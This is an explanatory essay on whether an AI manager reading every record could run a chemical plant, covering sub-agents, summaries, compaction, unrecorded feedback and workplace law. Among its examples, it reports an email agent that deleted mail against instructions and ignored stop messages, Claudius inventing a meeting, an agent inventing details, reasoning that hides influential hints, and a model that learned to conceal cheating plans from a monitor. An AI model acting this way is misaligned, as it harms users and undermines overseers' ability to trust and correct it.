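| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39 | 21 | 11 |
| Compaction | 36 | 24 | 13 |
| Notes saved in files | 44 | 31 | 8 |
| Using tools through code | 49 | 31 | 24 |

With all three models, code did best or tied for best. A program can loop through every page of a catalogue and return only the matches, which saves space in the context window. The agent also doesn't have to decide when it has seen enough. The small differences mean little because there were only 75 tasks. Compaction also started at 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, so many of their runs probably never reached it.

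### Splitting the reading among sub-agents

A program can't judge what a message means, so a manager with millions of tokens of staff writing might give parts of it to sub-agents, which read them and report back. The follow-up study *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict form of this, in which each sub-agent returns only its answer and not the work behind it. The manager then loses whatever the sub-agents left out, as it would with human subordinates. It also can't compare records that went to different sub-agents.

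Suppose eight sub-agents split 8,000 messages equally. The full set contains about 32 million pairs of messages. Each sub-agent can compare about 500,000 pairs among its 1,000 messages, so together they cover four million. Splitting the work saves computation because it cuts the number of comparisons about eightfold, but no sub-agent receives both messages in the other 28 million pairs, or seven eighths of the total. For groups of three messages, no sub-agent receives all three in over 98 per cent of cases.

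Some dangers show up only in such comparisons. Suppose three of the plant's units use catalyst from the same delivery. On one day, a filter at the first unit clogs early, the product at the second is slightly discoloured, and a pump at the third sounds rough. Each of these happens on 5 per cent of ordinary days. A contaminated delivery, which arrives one day in 1,000, would have an 80 per cent chance of causing each of them.

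A sub-agent that sees one sign should put the chance of contamination at 1.6 per cent. If its instructions are to report anything above 5 per cent, it will correctly leave contamination out of its report, and so will the other two. But the three signs together make contamination about 80 per cent likely, assuming that they are otherwise independent. The manager still receives three reports that all is well.

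The manager could divide the reading so that any two messages appear together in at least one sub-agent's context window. For one day of staff writing, it could make 14 parts, each slightly smaller than half a context window, and give each pair of parts to a different sub-agent. The 91 sub-agents would together read everything 13 times, which would cost about $690 at Fable 5.2's price. Covering every group of three messages would cost about $10,000. Covering just the pairs in a year's writing would cost nearly $100 million, so the manager would have to choose which comparisons to make. A model might also fail to connect two messages in the same window.

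Lowering the threshold for reporting takes fewer resources. If the plant has 1,000 kinds of weak sign and each appears by chance on one day in 20, the sub-agents will report about 50 a day. That would overwhelm most human managers, but an AI manager could read them all in seconds. Those 50 reports could be combined into 19,600 groups of three, nearly all of them meaningless, so the manager would need some idea of which units share a supplier to find the groups that matter.

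### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that combines code with sub-agents. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment instead of in the main model's context window. At first the main model receives little more than the input's length and opening words. It then writes programs that examine parts of the input and can call another model on each part, in a loop if necessary. The results stay in the programming environment, and the main model receives only short extracts unless it retrieves more.

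The researchers tested the system with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls. In one test, the system had to answer research questions about a set of 1,000 documents. Another test used part of Oolong, the counting benchmark, and the third used a version of Oolong adapted so that nearly every pair of entries mattered.

| Method | Research questions (6–11 million tokens) | Oolong (131,000 tokens) | Oolong pairs (32,000 tokens) |
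|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | Doesn't fit | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 71 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Code without model calls | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| Code with model calls | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Code with up to three levels of calls | 92 | 58 | 76 |

The research questions needed only a few documents each, so code that could search for them was nearly enough. On Oolong, code alone did worse than reading the input, because classifying the entries requires some understanding of what they mean, and without model calls the programs had to rely on keywords. The comparison is a little unfair to compaction, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5 nano to write its summaries to save money.

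The system read the entries separately and still found most of the right pairs, which seems to contradict the arithmetic of splitting. It could do this because the question specified which properties to compare. Model calls can label each entry with the relevant property, and an ordinary program can then check millions of pairs of labels. The same approach would find the contaminated catalyst, but only if somebody thought to ask for units that shared a delivery and behaved unusually on the same day.

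Deeper delegation can also go wrong. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, allowing a second level of calls lowered the Oolong score from 48 to 26, because errors in the model's code spread to the levels below. The reproduction *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which used two other open models, describes redundant calls that caused long delays and used enormous numbers of tokens. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a framework that encourages sub-agents, its success rate fell from 34 to 27 per cent. In one task it sent out many sub-agents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and invented some of the details.

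### Which summaries can be merged

Some summaries lose nothing when a manager combines them. If eight sub-agents each count the alarms in their part of the records, the sum of their counts is the exact total. If each reports its maximum temperature, the highest of the eight is the highest overall. The manager can split such work among any number of sub-agents without making the result less accurate.

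Averages need more care, because an average alone isn't enough to work out the new average when data is added. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin et al., 2026) gives an example. The lists (0, 2) and (1) both have an average of 1, but adding a zero to each changes the averages to 2/3 and 1/2. Sub-agents can avoid this problem by reporting their sums and counts as well.

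Medians have no such easy fix. Suppose the day shift's three repairs took 1, 2 and 9 hours and the night shift's took 3, 4 and 5. The shift medians are 2 and 4, and the median of all six repairs is 3.5. If each day repair had taken 2 hours and each night repair 4, the shift medians would still be 2 and 4, but the overall median would be 3. To find the overall median, a manager needs the individual times, or at least a fairly detailed table of them.

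Counting different people is also difficult. If 12 people on the day shift and eight on the night shift reported a stiff valve, the total could be anything from 12 to 20, because some may have worked both shifts. Song and colleagues estimate such totals with a method called HyperLogLog. It turns each person's identity into a random-looking binary number and records the longest run of zeros at the start of any number. About one number in 1,000 starts with ten zeros, so a long run suggests that many different people have appeared. Recording the same person again doesn't change the estimate, because the same person always produces the same number.

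In their version, 2,048 such records take up two kilobytes, and the typical error is about 2 per cent. To merge two summaries, the method keeps the larger of the two values for each record, which gives exactly the same result as processing all the data together. Song and colleagues confirmed this with data split into as many as 256 parts.

They then tested whether such summaries help language models make decisions, for example whether to act immediately because more than 100 users had reported an error. On 174 tasks, Google's Gemma 4 got 99 per cent right with the compact summaries and at most 43 per cent with the full records. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 got 92 and 31 per cent. In 80 of the tasks, the full records exceeded the models' 150,000-token limit, so those attempts counted as wrong. On the 94 tasks where the records fitted, both models still did better with the summaries: Gemma got 100 per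 cent right, compared with 80 with the full records, and Qwen got 97, compared with 57.

Exact totals improved scores only slightly over the estimates. On a larger set of 3,969 tasks, they raised Gemma's score from 99.2 to 100 per cent and Qwen's from 89 to 93 per cent. When the models wrote programs to calculate the answer, both scored 100 per cent on a sample of these tasks but used about 100 to 600 times as many output tokens.

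This is good evidence that a suitable summary can be much better than the raw records, even for a reader with room for both. But the system got each record's author and type from the dataset's labels. At the plant, a model would first have to recognise that "had to lean on the wheel again" describes a stiff valve.

Most judgements can't be merged. As the catalyst example shows, a plant can have a problem even when three units each report "no cause for concern". Sub-agents can sometimes report the strength of their evidence instead. Each sign in that example is 16 times as likely with contaminated catalyst as without it, so the manager can multiply the odds of contamination by 16 for each sign. After three signs, odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 4 to 1. This merges the evidence exactly, but only if the signs are independent and all three sub-agents are considering the same possible cause.

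### Compaction and the lost instruction

An agent that works for days eventually fills its context window with its instructions, messages and results. In compaction, a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier material. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumes some early details can safely be forgotten. The model has to choose which details to drop without information about what will come next.

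In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction" and began deleting her mail. She sent three messages over two minutes telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

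The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* relies on it too. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that she had earlier deleted all such instructions she could find, but may have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new.

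Even a small chance of losing an instruction at each compaction adds up. An AI manager that read everything the plant's staff wrote in one continuous session would fill its context window about seven times a day. If an instruction had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting a month.

This is fairly easy to prevent for rules that someone knows are important. Software can put the original instructions back into the window after every compaction, which might also have helped Luna with its employee handbook. Giving the email agent no permission to delete anything would be safer still, because the rule would then hold whether or not it was in the window. But these measures don't protect a detail that becomes important only later, such as a note from March about a rough-sounding pump.

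### Notes and reports in Project Vend

In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It kept notes on matters such as cash balances because, Anthropic says, the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window.

The notes didn't make Claudius consistent. After a customer questioned its discounts for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its notes also once included a meeting with Anthropic's security team that it had made up. Anyone reading those notes later, including Claudius itself, would have had to check elsewhere to tell that entry from a real one.

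Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a management layer in the project's second phase. Claudius had to report over the messaging service Slack to a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Cash set targets and approved financial decisions. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low, a subtraction error that an ordinary program would not have made.

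Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash, its chief executive, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, neither agent noticed that American law bans trading in onion futures.

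Two other changes seem to have helped more. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Both gave the agent making the decision direct access to the relevant record, with no report to a superior in between. Anthropic also switched to newer models and made several other changes, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

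### Going back to the source

An AI manager can go back to the original records at any time, which gives it a large advantage over the head of a human hierarchy. A plant manager who doubts a monthly report can ask the shift supervisors what happened, but they may have forgotten, and the original records are far too long for a person to reread. The AI manager can reread a day of staff writing for $53, with a new question in mind. As long as the plant keeps the records, the AI manager can recover what a bad summary left out.

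An AI manager can also audit its sub-agents by giving the same material to another reader. In Song and colleagues' study, when the correct total was replaced with a false one that implied a different decision, Gemma followed the false total every time and Qwen did so in 93 per cent of cases. This was reasonable, because the models had no records to check the total against, but it means that a manager working only from reports will act on a report even when it is wrong.

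Random audits find common faults better than rare ones. If three of 1,000 reports leave out something vital, a random sample of 50 has only a 14 per cent chance of including any of the three. A checker that runs on the same model may also overlook the same things, as Cash did with the onions.

It is harder to know when to go back to the raw data. If none of the reports shows a problem, they give the manager no reason to doubt them. The agent that stopped after 100 products could have fetched the rest with another request, but it believed it had seen the whole catalogue. Rational inattention has the same problem, because the manager uses beliefs from its earlier summaries to decide where to look.

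Fixed rules can cover part of this. A program can compare the number of records a sub-agent read with the number that exist, which would have caught the missing products. The plant can also require its manager to reread the original records before any decision that is hard to reverse. For the larger batch, rereading a day of staff writing is worth the cost if the chance of preventing the $50,000 loss is more than about 1 in 1,000.

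Further questions about the same material would be even cheaper, at about $1.30 each with caching, so the manager could ask hundreds before approving the batch. It could include questions that will probably turn up nothing, and even have another model suggest some. The questions would still have to include whether the three units took catalyst from the same delivery.

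## What never enters the record

An AI manager can query its records hundreds of times before it approves a larger batch, but it will find only what they contain. If an operator hears the cooling pump running rough and goes home without mentioning it, the manager won't find that observation in the records. Unrecorded feedback is any information that a worker or machine could have provided but that never became a record.

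A plant may have no instrument that measures a problem. The person who knows about it may be unable to put it into words, or may prefer to keep quiet. People may also change what they write because they know a manager reads everything.

### The light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. Within seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close again. The control system cut the power that had opened the valve, which turned off a light on the control panel, but the valve had stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor's core melted.

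The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve had closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. It would have gone out whether the valve closed or stuck, so even a perfect reader couldn't have learned from it which had happened.

At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the water level over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a separate tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into that tank, so its level rose while the core was running dry. The operators concluded that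 there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

Several other readings could have revealed the leak:

| Reading | Why it pointed to a leak |
|---|---|
| The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | An emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open |
| Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose | A senior engineer had never seen this combination before |
| An alarm signalled high water in the containment building's sump at 4:11 | Water was escaping from somewhere |
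| Temperature and pressure in the building rose | Steam was escaping too |
| The coolant pumps began to shake shortly after 5:00 | They were pumping steam mixed with water |

The operators had reasons to discount some of these. A valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe's temperature reading was often close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat came from the valve's brief opening. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that listed them ran more than an hour behind.

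Being able to read more might well have helped here. A model can read 100 alarms in a moment, and if it had also read the wiring diagrams, it could have known how little the light indicated. Even allowing for hindsight, five separate signs of a leak are hard to dismiss. But no reader could have recovered the true values after several instruments went off their scales.

Some of the most useful evidence was in other organisations' files. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had also interfered with the emergency water after watching the pressurizer level rise. The Kemeny Commission found that an engineer at the manufacturer had warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Nobody told the companies that ran these reactors how to respond correctly. An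 AI manager at Three Mile Island could have read that memo quickly, but only if the manufacturer had given it access.

### What more sensors can fix

The obvious remedy for a missing instrument is to add one. After the accident, the regulator required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, as the NRC's *Task II.D* records. The physics is not difficult. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests on six types of valve, in which the noise was between 100 and 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. A microphone on the pipe would have shown the operators whether the valve was open, which the light could not do.

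But the misleading light was itself an extra indicator that the plant had added after the same valve stuck open during start-up tests. Whoever chose it knew which failure to worry about, but still chose a light that showed whether the valve was receiving power instead of whether it was open.

An AI manager could help to find such gaps by listing every condition that its decisions depend on, tracing each instrument's wiring to see what it really measures, and reporting the conditions that no instrument measures. For reactor 3, this might produce the entry "condition of cooling pump bearings: no instrument". Few engineers have time to do this for a whole plant, and a model could repeat it after every modification. The list would still leave out conditions that nobody, including the model, had thought of. The designers at Three Mile Island, for example, knew that a core needs water but assumed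 that the vessel would stay full.

Sensors also fail. If the plant added another 10,000 and each failed once in ten years, it would have about three new failures a day. Some failed sensors would produce a blank, which is easy to spot, but others would keep producing plausible numbers. Each added sensor gives the manager another reading to check against the rest before acting.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

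Much of the knowledge a plant depends on is in people's heads. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) calls part of this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Its examples include a shipper who makes a living from half-empty tramp steamers and someone who knows of a machine standing idle. Hayek was arguing against the central planning of whole economies, but the chemical plant has plenty of the same sort of knowledge. For example, an operator may know there is a spare pump behind the workshop.

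Hayek thought that this knowledge "cannot be conveyed to any central authority in statistical form", because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for a decision. A count of the plant's spare pumps wouldn't show that one has a cracked casing. This is a good argument against a planning ministry with a table of totals, but a weaker one against an AI manager, which could read a 300-word note on each of 1,000 pumps for about $3. Knowledge of the cracked casing is merely dispersed. Somebody has it and could write it down in a sentence that a reader at headquarters could use.

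Another part of Hayek's argument holds up better. He said that local knowledge is useful only if the people who have it make the decisions or actively cooperate in them. He wrote that businesses keep going by constantly adjusting to circumstances "not known the day before". Suppose the AI manager wants to repair the cooling pump tonight and asks the maintenance supervisor to postpone three of the 12 jobs in progress. The supervisor has never ranked the 220 possible choices and starts to think about them only when asked, then remembers that one job needs scaffolding that has to go back on Thursday and that the fitter on another is about to take leave.

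Some knowledge isn't in the records, so an AI manager can't get it by reading faster. Even the supervisor has no answer to some questions until somebody has to choose. The manager can ask the supervisor or leave the choice to them, but it can't look the answer up. Other knowledge comes only from doing the work, as when a fitter finds out that a bolt has seized by trying to turn it.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from thousands, but usually can't explain how. They attend to the whole face by relying on features that they don't notice separately. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* adds that his idea of tacit knowledge included the hunches and informed guesses that guide people when they explore something new.

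Polanyi considered an objection, similar to today's argument about AI, that people might be able to express what they know if they had the right tools. The police had begun to give witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which they could assemble a good likeness of a suspect. Polanyi replied that the witnesses had known more than they could tell before they saw the pictures, and that they still couldn't explain how they matched a picture to their memory.

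For a manager, however, that reply matters less than whether the likeness is good enough to act on. Software learned to recognise faces very well from labelled photographs, without anyone explaining how people do it. A model could learn to detect a failing pump by its sound in the same way, from recordings of pumps and a list of those that later broke down, so the operator would not have to describe the noise.

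*Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, a blog post by carlotorniai about Block's premise that work leaves records, gives the example of a technician who can hear a bearing failing before any sensor detects it. To learn to do this from sound, an AI system would need suitable recordings and enough failures. If a plant had 100 similar pumps and each broke down once in five years, it would collect 20 examples a year, spread over several kinds of fault. The technician may also be relying on a smell or a tremor in the floor, which a microphone would miss.

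Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much of this local know-how transferable to headquarters. In *Context Engineering*, cpwalker, who builds AI systems for legal work, objects that their model treats knowledge as either captured or not, with no loss and no cost. cpwalker describes a start-up that accepted risky contract terms for its first three years because it needed the business. An AI trained on all of its contracts would learn to treat those terms as normal. The lawyers who were there know which contracts to ignore, but the contracts don't include that information. Recording every decision can therefore do harm if the reasons aren't recorded too.

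cpwalker's experience also supports recording. A system cpwalker built to analyse hundreds of sales calls found that customers in one part of the market were describing the same unmet need in almost identical words. No one on the team had noticed, because each salesperson heard only a few of the calls. The system worked partly because someone who knew the company had written instructions on what mattered. cpwalker accepts that experts could train some of their judgement directly into a model, but points out that what the model learned would not be updated after training ended.

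### Harm that is in the chart but not in the report

Hospitals provide the best measurements of how much goes unreported, although these partly support reading raw records directly. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took a random sample of patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Nurses and other reviewers screened the records of 780 patients, and doctors then examined the suspicious cases. They identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anybody had made a mistake.

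The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events. Of the 293 events covered in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), staff had reported 40, or 14 per cent. They had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood-thinning drugs.

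The hospitals' administrators thought that 62 per cent of all the events went unreported because staff hadn't seen anything to report. Often there was no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a type that staff usually reported but hadn't in this case, which administrators put down to lack of time and to people assuming that a colleague would do it. None of the hospitals where inspectors interviewed administrators had a list of events that staff had to report.

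Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events. A fall is sudden and visible, while an infection develops over days. An AI manager that read every incident report would therefore identify a problem with falls at these hospitals, but hardly any with catheters. Many administrators worried that such reporting patterns would draw effort towards easily identified harm and away from complications such as blood clots. carlotorniai raises a similar worry about Block, whose model might favour what shows up in transactions over what doesn't.

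But every one of these harms had left traces in a medical record, because the reviewers found them there. If a patient's chart runs to 100,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 can read it for 80 cents. The argument for skipping the summaries is strong for this kind of loss, because the chart is closer to the event than the incident report that summarizes it, and a model could read every chart without waiting for a nurse to fill in a form. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, argues for automated monitoring of health records for much the same reasons. It holds that staff overlook harm, or don't think of it as reportable, far more often than they keep quiet about it.

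A follow-up study suggests that hospitals catch more harm when they look in more places. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) examined patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events (35 per cent) and missed 49 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the remaining 16 per cent had been captured. The share captured rose from 14 to 35 per cent partly because the second study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Those systems seem to have caught most of the captured events, since reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of them and real-time monitoring 40 per cent.

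An AI manager that read the charts would still have to decide what counts as harm. Hospital staff didn't consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that they found a fifth hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Staff thought they should have captured only 8 per cent of the missed events. An AI manager that used the hospitals' own definitions would have missed many of the same events. Finding an event doesn't guarantee action either. Of 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information, the hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

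These studies also miss any harm that nobody wrote in the chart. Fox and colleagues found that doctors' notes often leave things out, so the true rate of harm may be higher than either study's figure.

### Why people keep quiet

Employees sometimes deliberately keep concerns to themselves. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in a range of industries, 85 per cent of whom said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen in a bad light, for instance as troublemakers. Many thought that speaking up would damage a relationship or wouldn't change anything. The sample is small, and people's accounts of their own motives aren't always reliable, but it's easy to understand why someone would think speaking up is pointless. After an incident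 in April 1978 an operator at Three Mile Island complained to his superiors about the control room, and the Kemeny Commission found that the company did nothing about it.

Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of a 2004 paper by Leveson, concludes that a safety control structure has already failed if fear suppresses the feedback that should travel upwards, even if no accident has happened.

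When workers don't report problems, the remaining records also become misleading. In a study of eight hospital units in the 1990s, Amy Edmondson expected the better-run units to have fewer medication errors. But the units where nurses found their manager open and approachable had more recorded errors, probably because people there were more willing to talk about them. An AI manager that ranked the plant's shifts by number of reported faults could therefore rate the crew most afraid to report faults as the safest.

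An AI manager could do better by checking the reports against records kept for other reasons. If the night shift reports no trouble with valves but takes three times as many valve seals from the store as the day shift, someone is making unreported repairs. Human managers rarely have time to compare fault reports with stock records, so this is one of the more promising uses of an AI that reads quickly. But the comparison works only where trouble uses up something the plant counts, so it can't show that an operator listened to a pump and decided to do nothing.

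People may also keep quiet because others heard the same noise. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n operators walk past the pump and each would gain b from having it repaired, whoever reports it. Reporting costs c, which is less than b, in paperwork and awkward questions. If they all behave alike and can't coordinate, each will stay silent with a probability that makes reporting and staying silent equally attractive. The probability that nobody reports the pump is then

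(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If the burden of reporting is a fifth of the benefit of the repair, two operators will both stay silent 4 per cent of the time, and ten operators will all stay silent 17 per cent of the time. Extra witnesses therefore make a report less likely.

An AI manager could collect unrecorded information by calling each operator at the end of the shift and asking, "Did anything sound or feel unusual tonight?" Operators who had noticed something would then have to lie to withhold it, which most people find harder than not volunteering it. No human plant manager could interview 1,000 people a day, but an AI could. The main cost would be staff time, since five minutes each for 1,000 people is about 83 paid hours a day. Running the model would cost very little in comparison.

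There is some evidence that people are more open with a machine. In 2014 Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those told that a computer controlled it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and showed more sadness.

This probably doesn't apply to an AI manager. The participants seem to have relaxed because they thought no one was there to judge them, whereas the plant's operators would be talking to their boss. Someone who has heard about the dismissal Luna recommended will think carefully before telling a similar system that they left the pump running for an hour.

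Aviation deals with this by having pilots report to an agency that can't punish them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976. The chemical plant could copy it by using a separate AI interviewer, run by an outside body, that never tells the AI manager who said what. The manager would then get more honest information but without the details, so it would again be working from a summary.

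### Records that change when someone reads them

Experience with people suggests that records would change if a manager began to read them all, though the argument for direct reading tends to assume they would stay the same. In a 2012 study of a mobile phone factory in China, Ethan Bernstein placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers. The students learned that their colleagues had found faster ways to do the job but hid them whenever a manager was in sight, because following the official method was easier than explaining an unofficial one. The factory had an open layout so that managers could see everything. When Bernstein hung curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent.

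These managers could see the workers clearly, but the workers behaved differently because they were being watched. An AI manager with cameras on every line would have the same problem, even though it would have far more footage.

People also learn to write for software. In 2011 two finance researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in company reports, and investors began using it in programs that read the reports. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues later found that companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads cut back on the listed words, but not on negative words from an older, general dictionary. At the plant, operators might notice that writing "rough" in a log leads to an inspection and an hour of forms, and start writing "slight noise" instead. A model could learn the new phrase in time, but the operators could then change it again.

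Recording meetings has mixed effects. In 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings five years after they took place. Most members had not known that transcripts existed, so economists could compare how they spoke before and after the decision. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found that newer members conformed more, but that they prepared better, and judged the overall effect on the quality of information to be positive.

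A recorded maintenance meeting might likewise contain better figures and fewer objections. If people voice their objections in the car park instead, the AI manager will have a longer record than before, but it won't include the doubt about the pump. The plant could reduce this effect by promising to use the recordings only for fixing equipment, but people would have to believe the promise, and they would probably stop believing it after a single dismissal based on a recording.

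### What the law puts out of reach

The law also keeps some records from an AI manager. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery services that organise people's work through automated systems. It forbids them to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, including those with other workers and with their representatives. The companies also may not collect personal data while a worker is neither working nor offering to work. A human must make any decision to end a worker's contract or close an account.

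The directive wouldn't normally apply to a chemical plant with its own employees, but other European law would. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on an account meant for work, then dismissed him for using it privately. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. Courts have to consider whether the employer warned the employee in advance, how far the monitoring went and whether something less intrusive would have been enough. An employer that read every message on the site just because it was cheap would find it hard to show that nothing less intrusive would have been enough. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

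American employers have much more freedom to read messages on their own systems, especially if staff have agreed to it. But even they can't access a conversation about the pump that two operators have on their own phones.

These limits keep some information from the manager. They may also preserve some, because people who know a channel is private will say things there that they wouldn't say anywhere else. One of them may then decide to tell the supervisor.

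### AI workers that log every step

Patel's imagined company avoids many of these problems because its workers are AIs too. Software can record every document an AI agent opens, every command it gives and every word it writes, so its observations don't go unrecorded. When the agent in the study by Zeng and colleagues miscopied a vibration level, both numbers were in its log and a checker could find the error, whereas a human who misreads a dial usually records only the wrong number.

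A log of actions shows what an agent did, but the agent's reasons are harder to find. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint at the answer, such as a note claiming to come from a professor. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, a manager who read every word would have found a reasonable argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

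Those models are old now, and the rate varies by model and task. The reasoning can still be very useful, especially on hard problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps, but reading more of it doesn't reveal which parts are missing.

An AI's records can also become less informative when people act on what they read in them. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalised the model during training each time a second model spotted such a plan, it learned to keep the plans out of its reasoning but went on cheating. The plant would lose information in much the same way if it punished operators for writing "rough".

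A company could try to record the agent's internal computation as well as its words. Llama 3.1 70B, the open model from the earlier example, passes 8,192 numbers through each of its 80 layers for every token, or about 1.3 megabytes per token. A thousand such agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, would generate nearly six petabytes a day. Researchers can read some concepts from these numbers, but they can't yet reliably determine why a model made a particular decision.

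Running the agent again is easier and often more informative. If an AI scheduler approved the larger batch with the operator's note in its context window, the manager can repeat the decision 100 times without the note and 100 times with it. Approval in 95 runs without the note and 94 with it would suggest that the note made no practical difference. The manager can't run this test on a shift supervisor, who remembers the first decision and how it turned out.

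The test requires exactly the same inputs, model version and settings. A company that rents its models would have to run such tests before the developer retires that version, because afterwards the company has only the log.

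## The weighing that remains when everything has been read

Suppose the chemical plant's AI manager can see every existing record and reads them all without error or misjudging what matters, as today's models do. It still has to reduce 864 million sensor readings and a day of staff writing to one answer, such as whether to run the larger batch tonight. The residual aggregation problem is the loss that remains when a manager has access to every existing record.

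A decision always turns many records into one action, but this doesn't have to lose anything that matters.

### Summaries that lose nothing

Suppose the plant tests a standby pump 200 times and it fails to start ten times. If the pump has the same chance p of failing in every test, and no test affects another, the probability of any particular sequence with ten failures is p^10 × (1 − p)^190. The order of the failures doesn't affect this probability, so a manager learns as much about p from the number of tests and failures as from the full list of results.

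Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, an idea Ronald Fisher introduced in 1920. A summary is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, given the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on that quantity. Here, given ten failures, every order is equally likely whether p is 1 per cent or 20 per cent, so the order carries no information about p.

The same count becomes lossy if the manager wants to know whether the failures cluster on night shifts. Suppose the plant ran half the tests at night. The total is ten whether five or nine of the failures happened at night. If the time of day made no difference, nine or more would happen at night less than once in 100 times, so nine night failures would be a good reason to look at how the night crew starts the pump. Separate counts for day and night would show this, but the manager would need the dates to tell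 whether the pump was wearing out.

The count also can't show whether the assumptions behind it hold. For example, a flat battery might have caused five failures in a row, which would mean the tests weren't independent. A manager with the full list can check this before using the count. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the full list is never worse than the count, but it may be no better.

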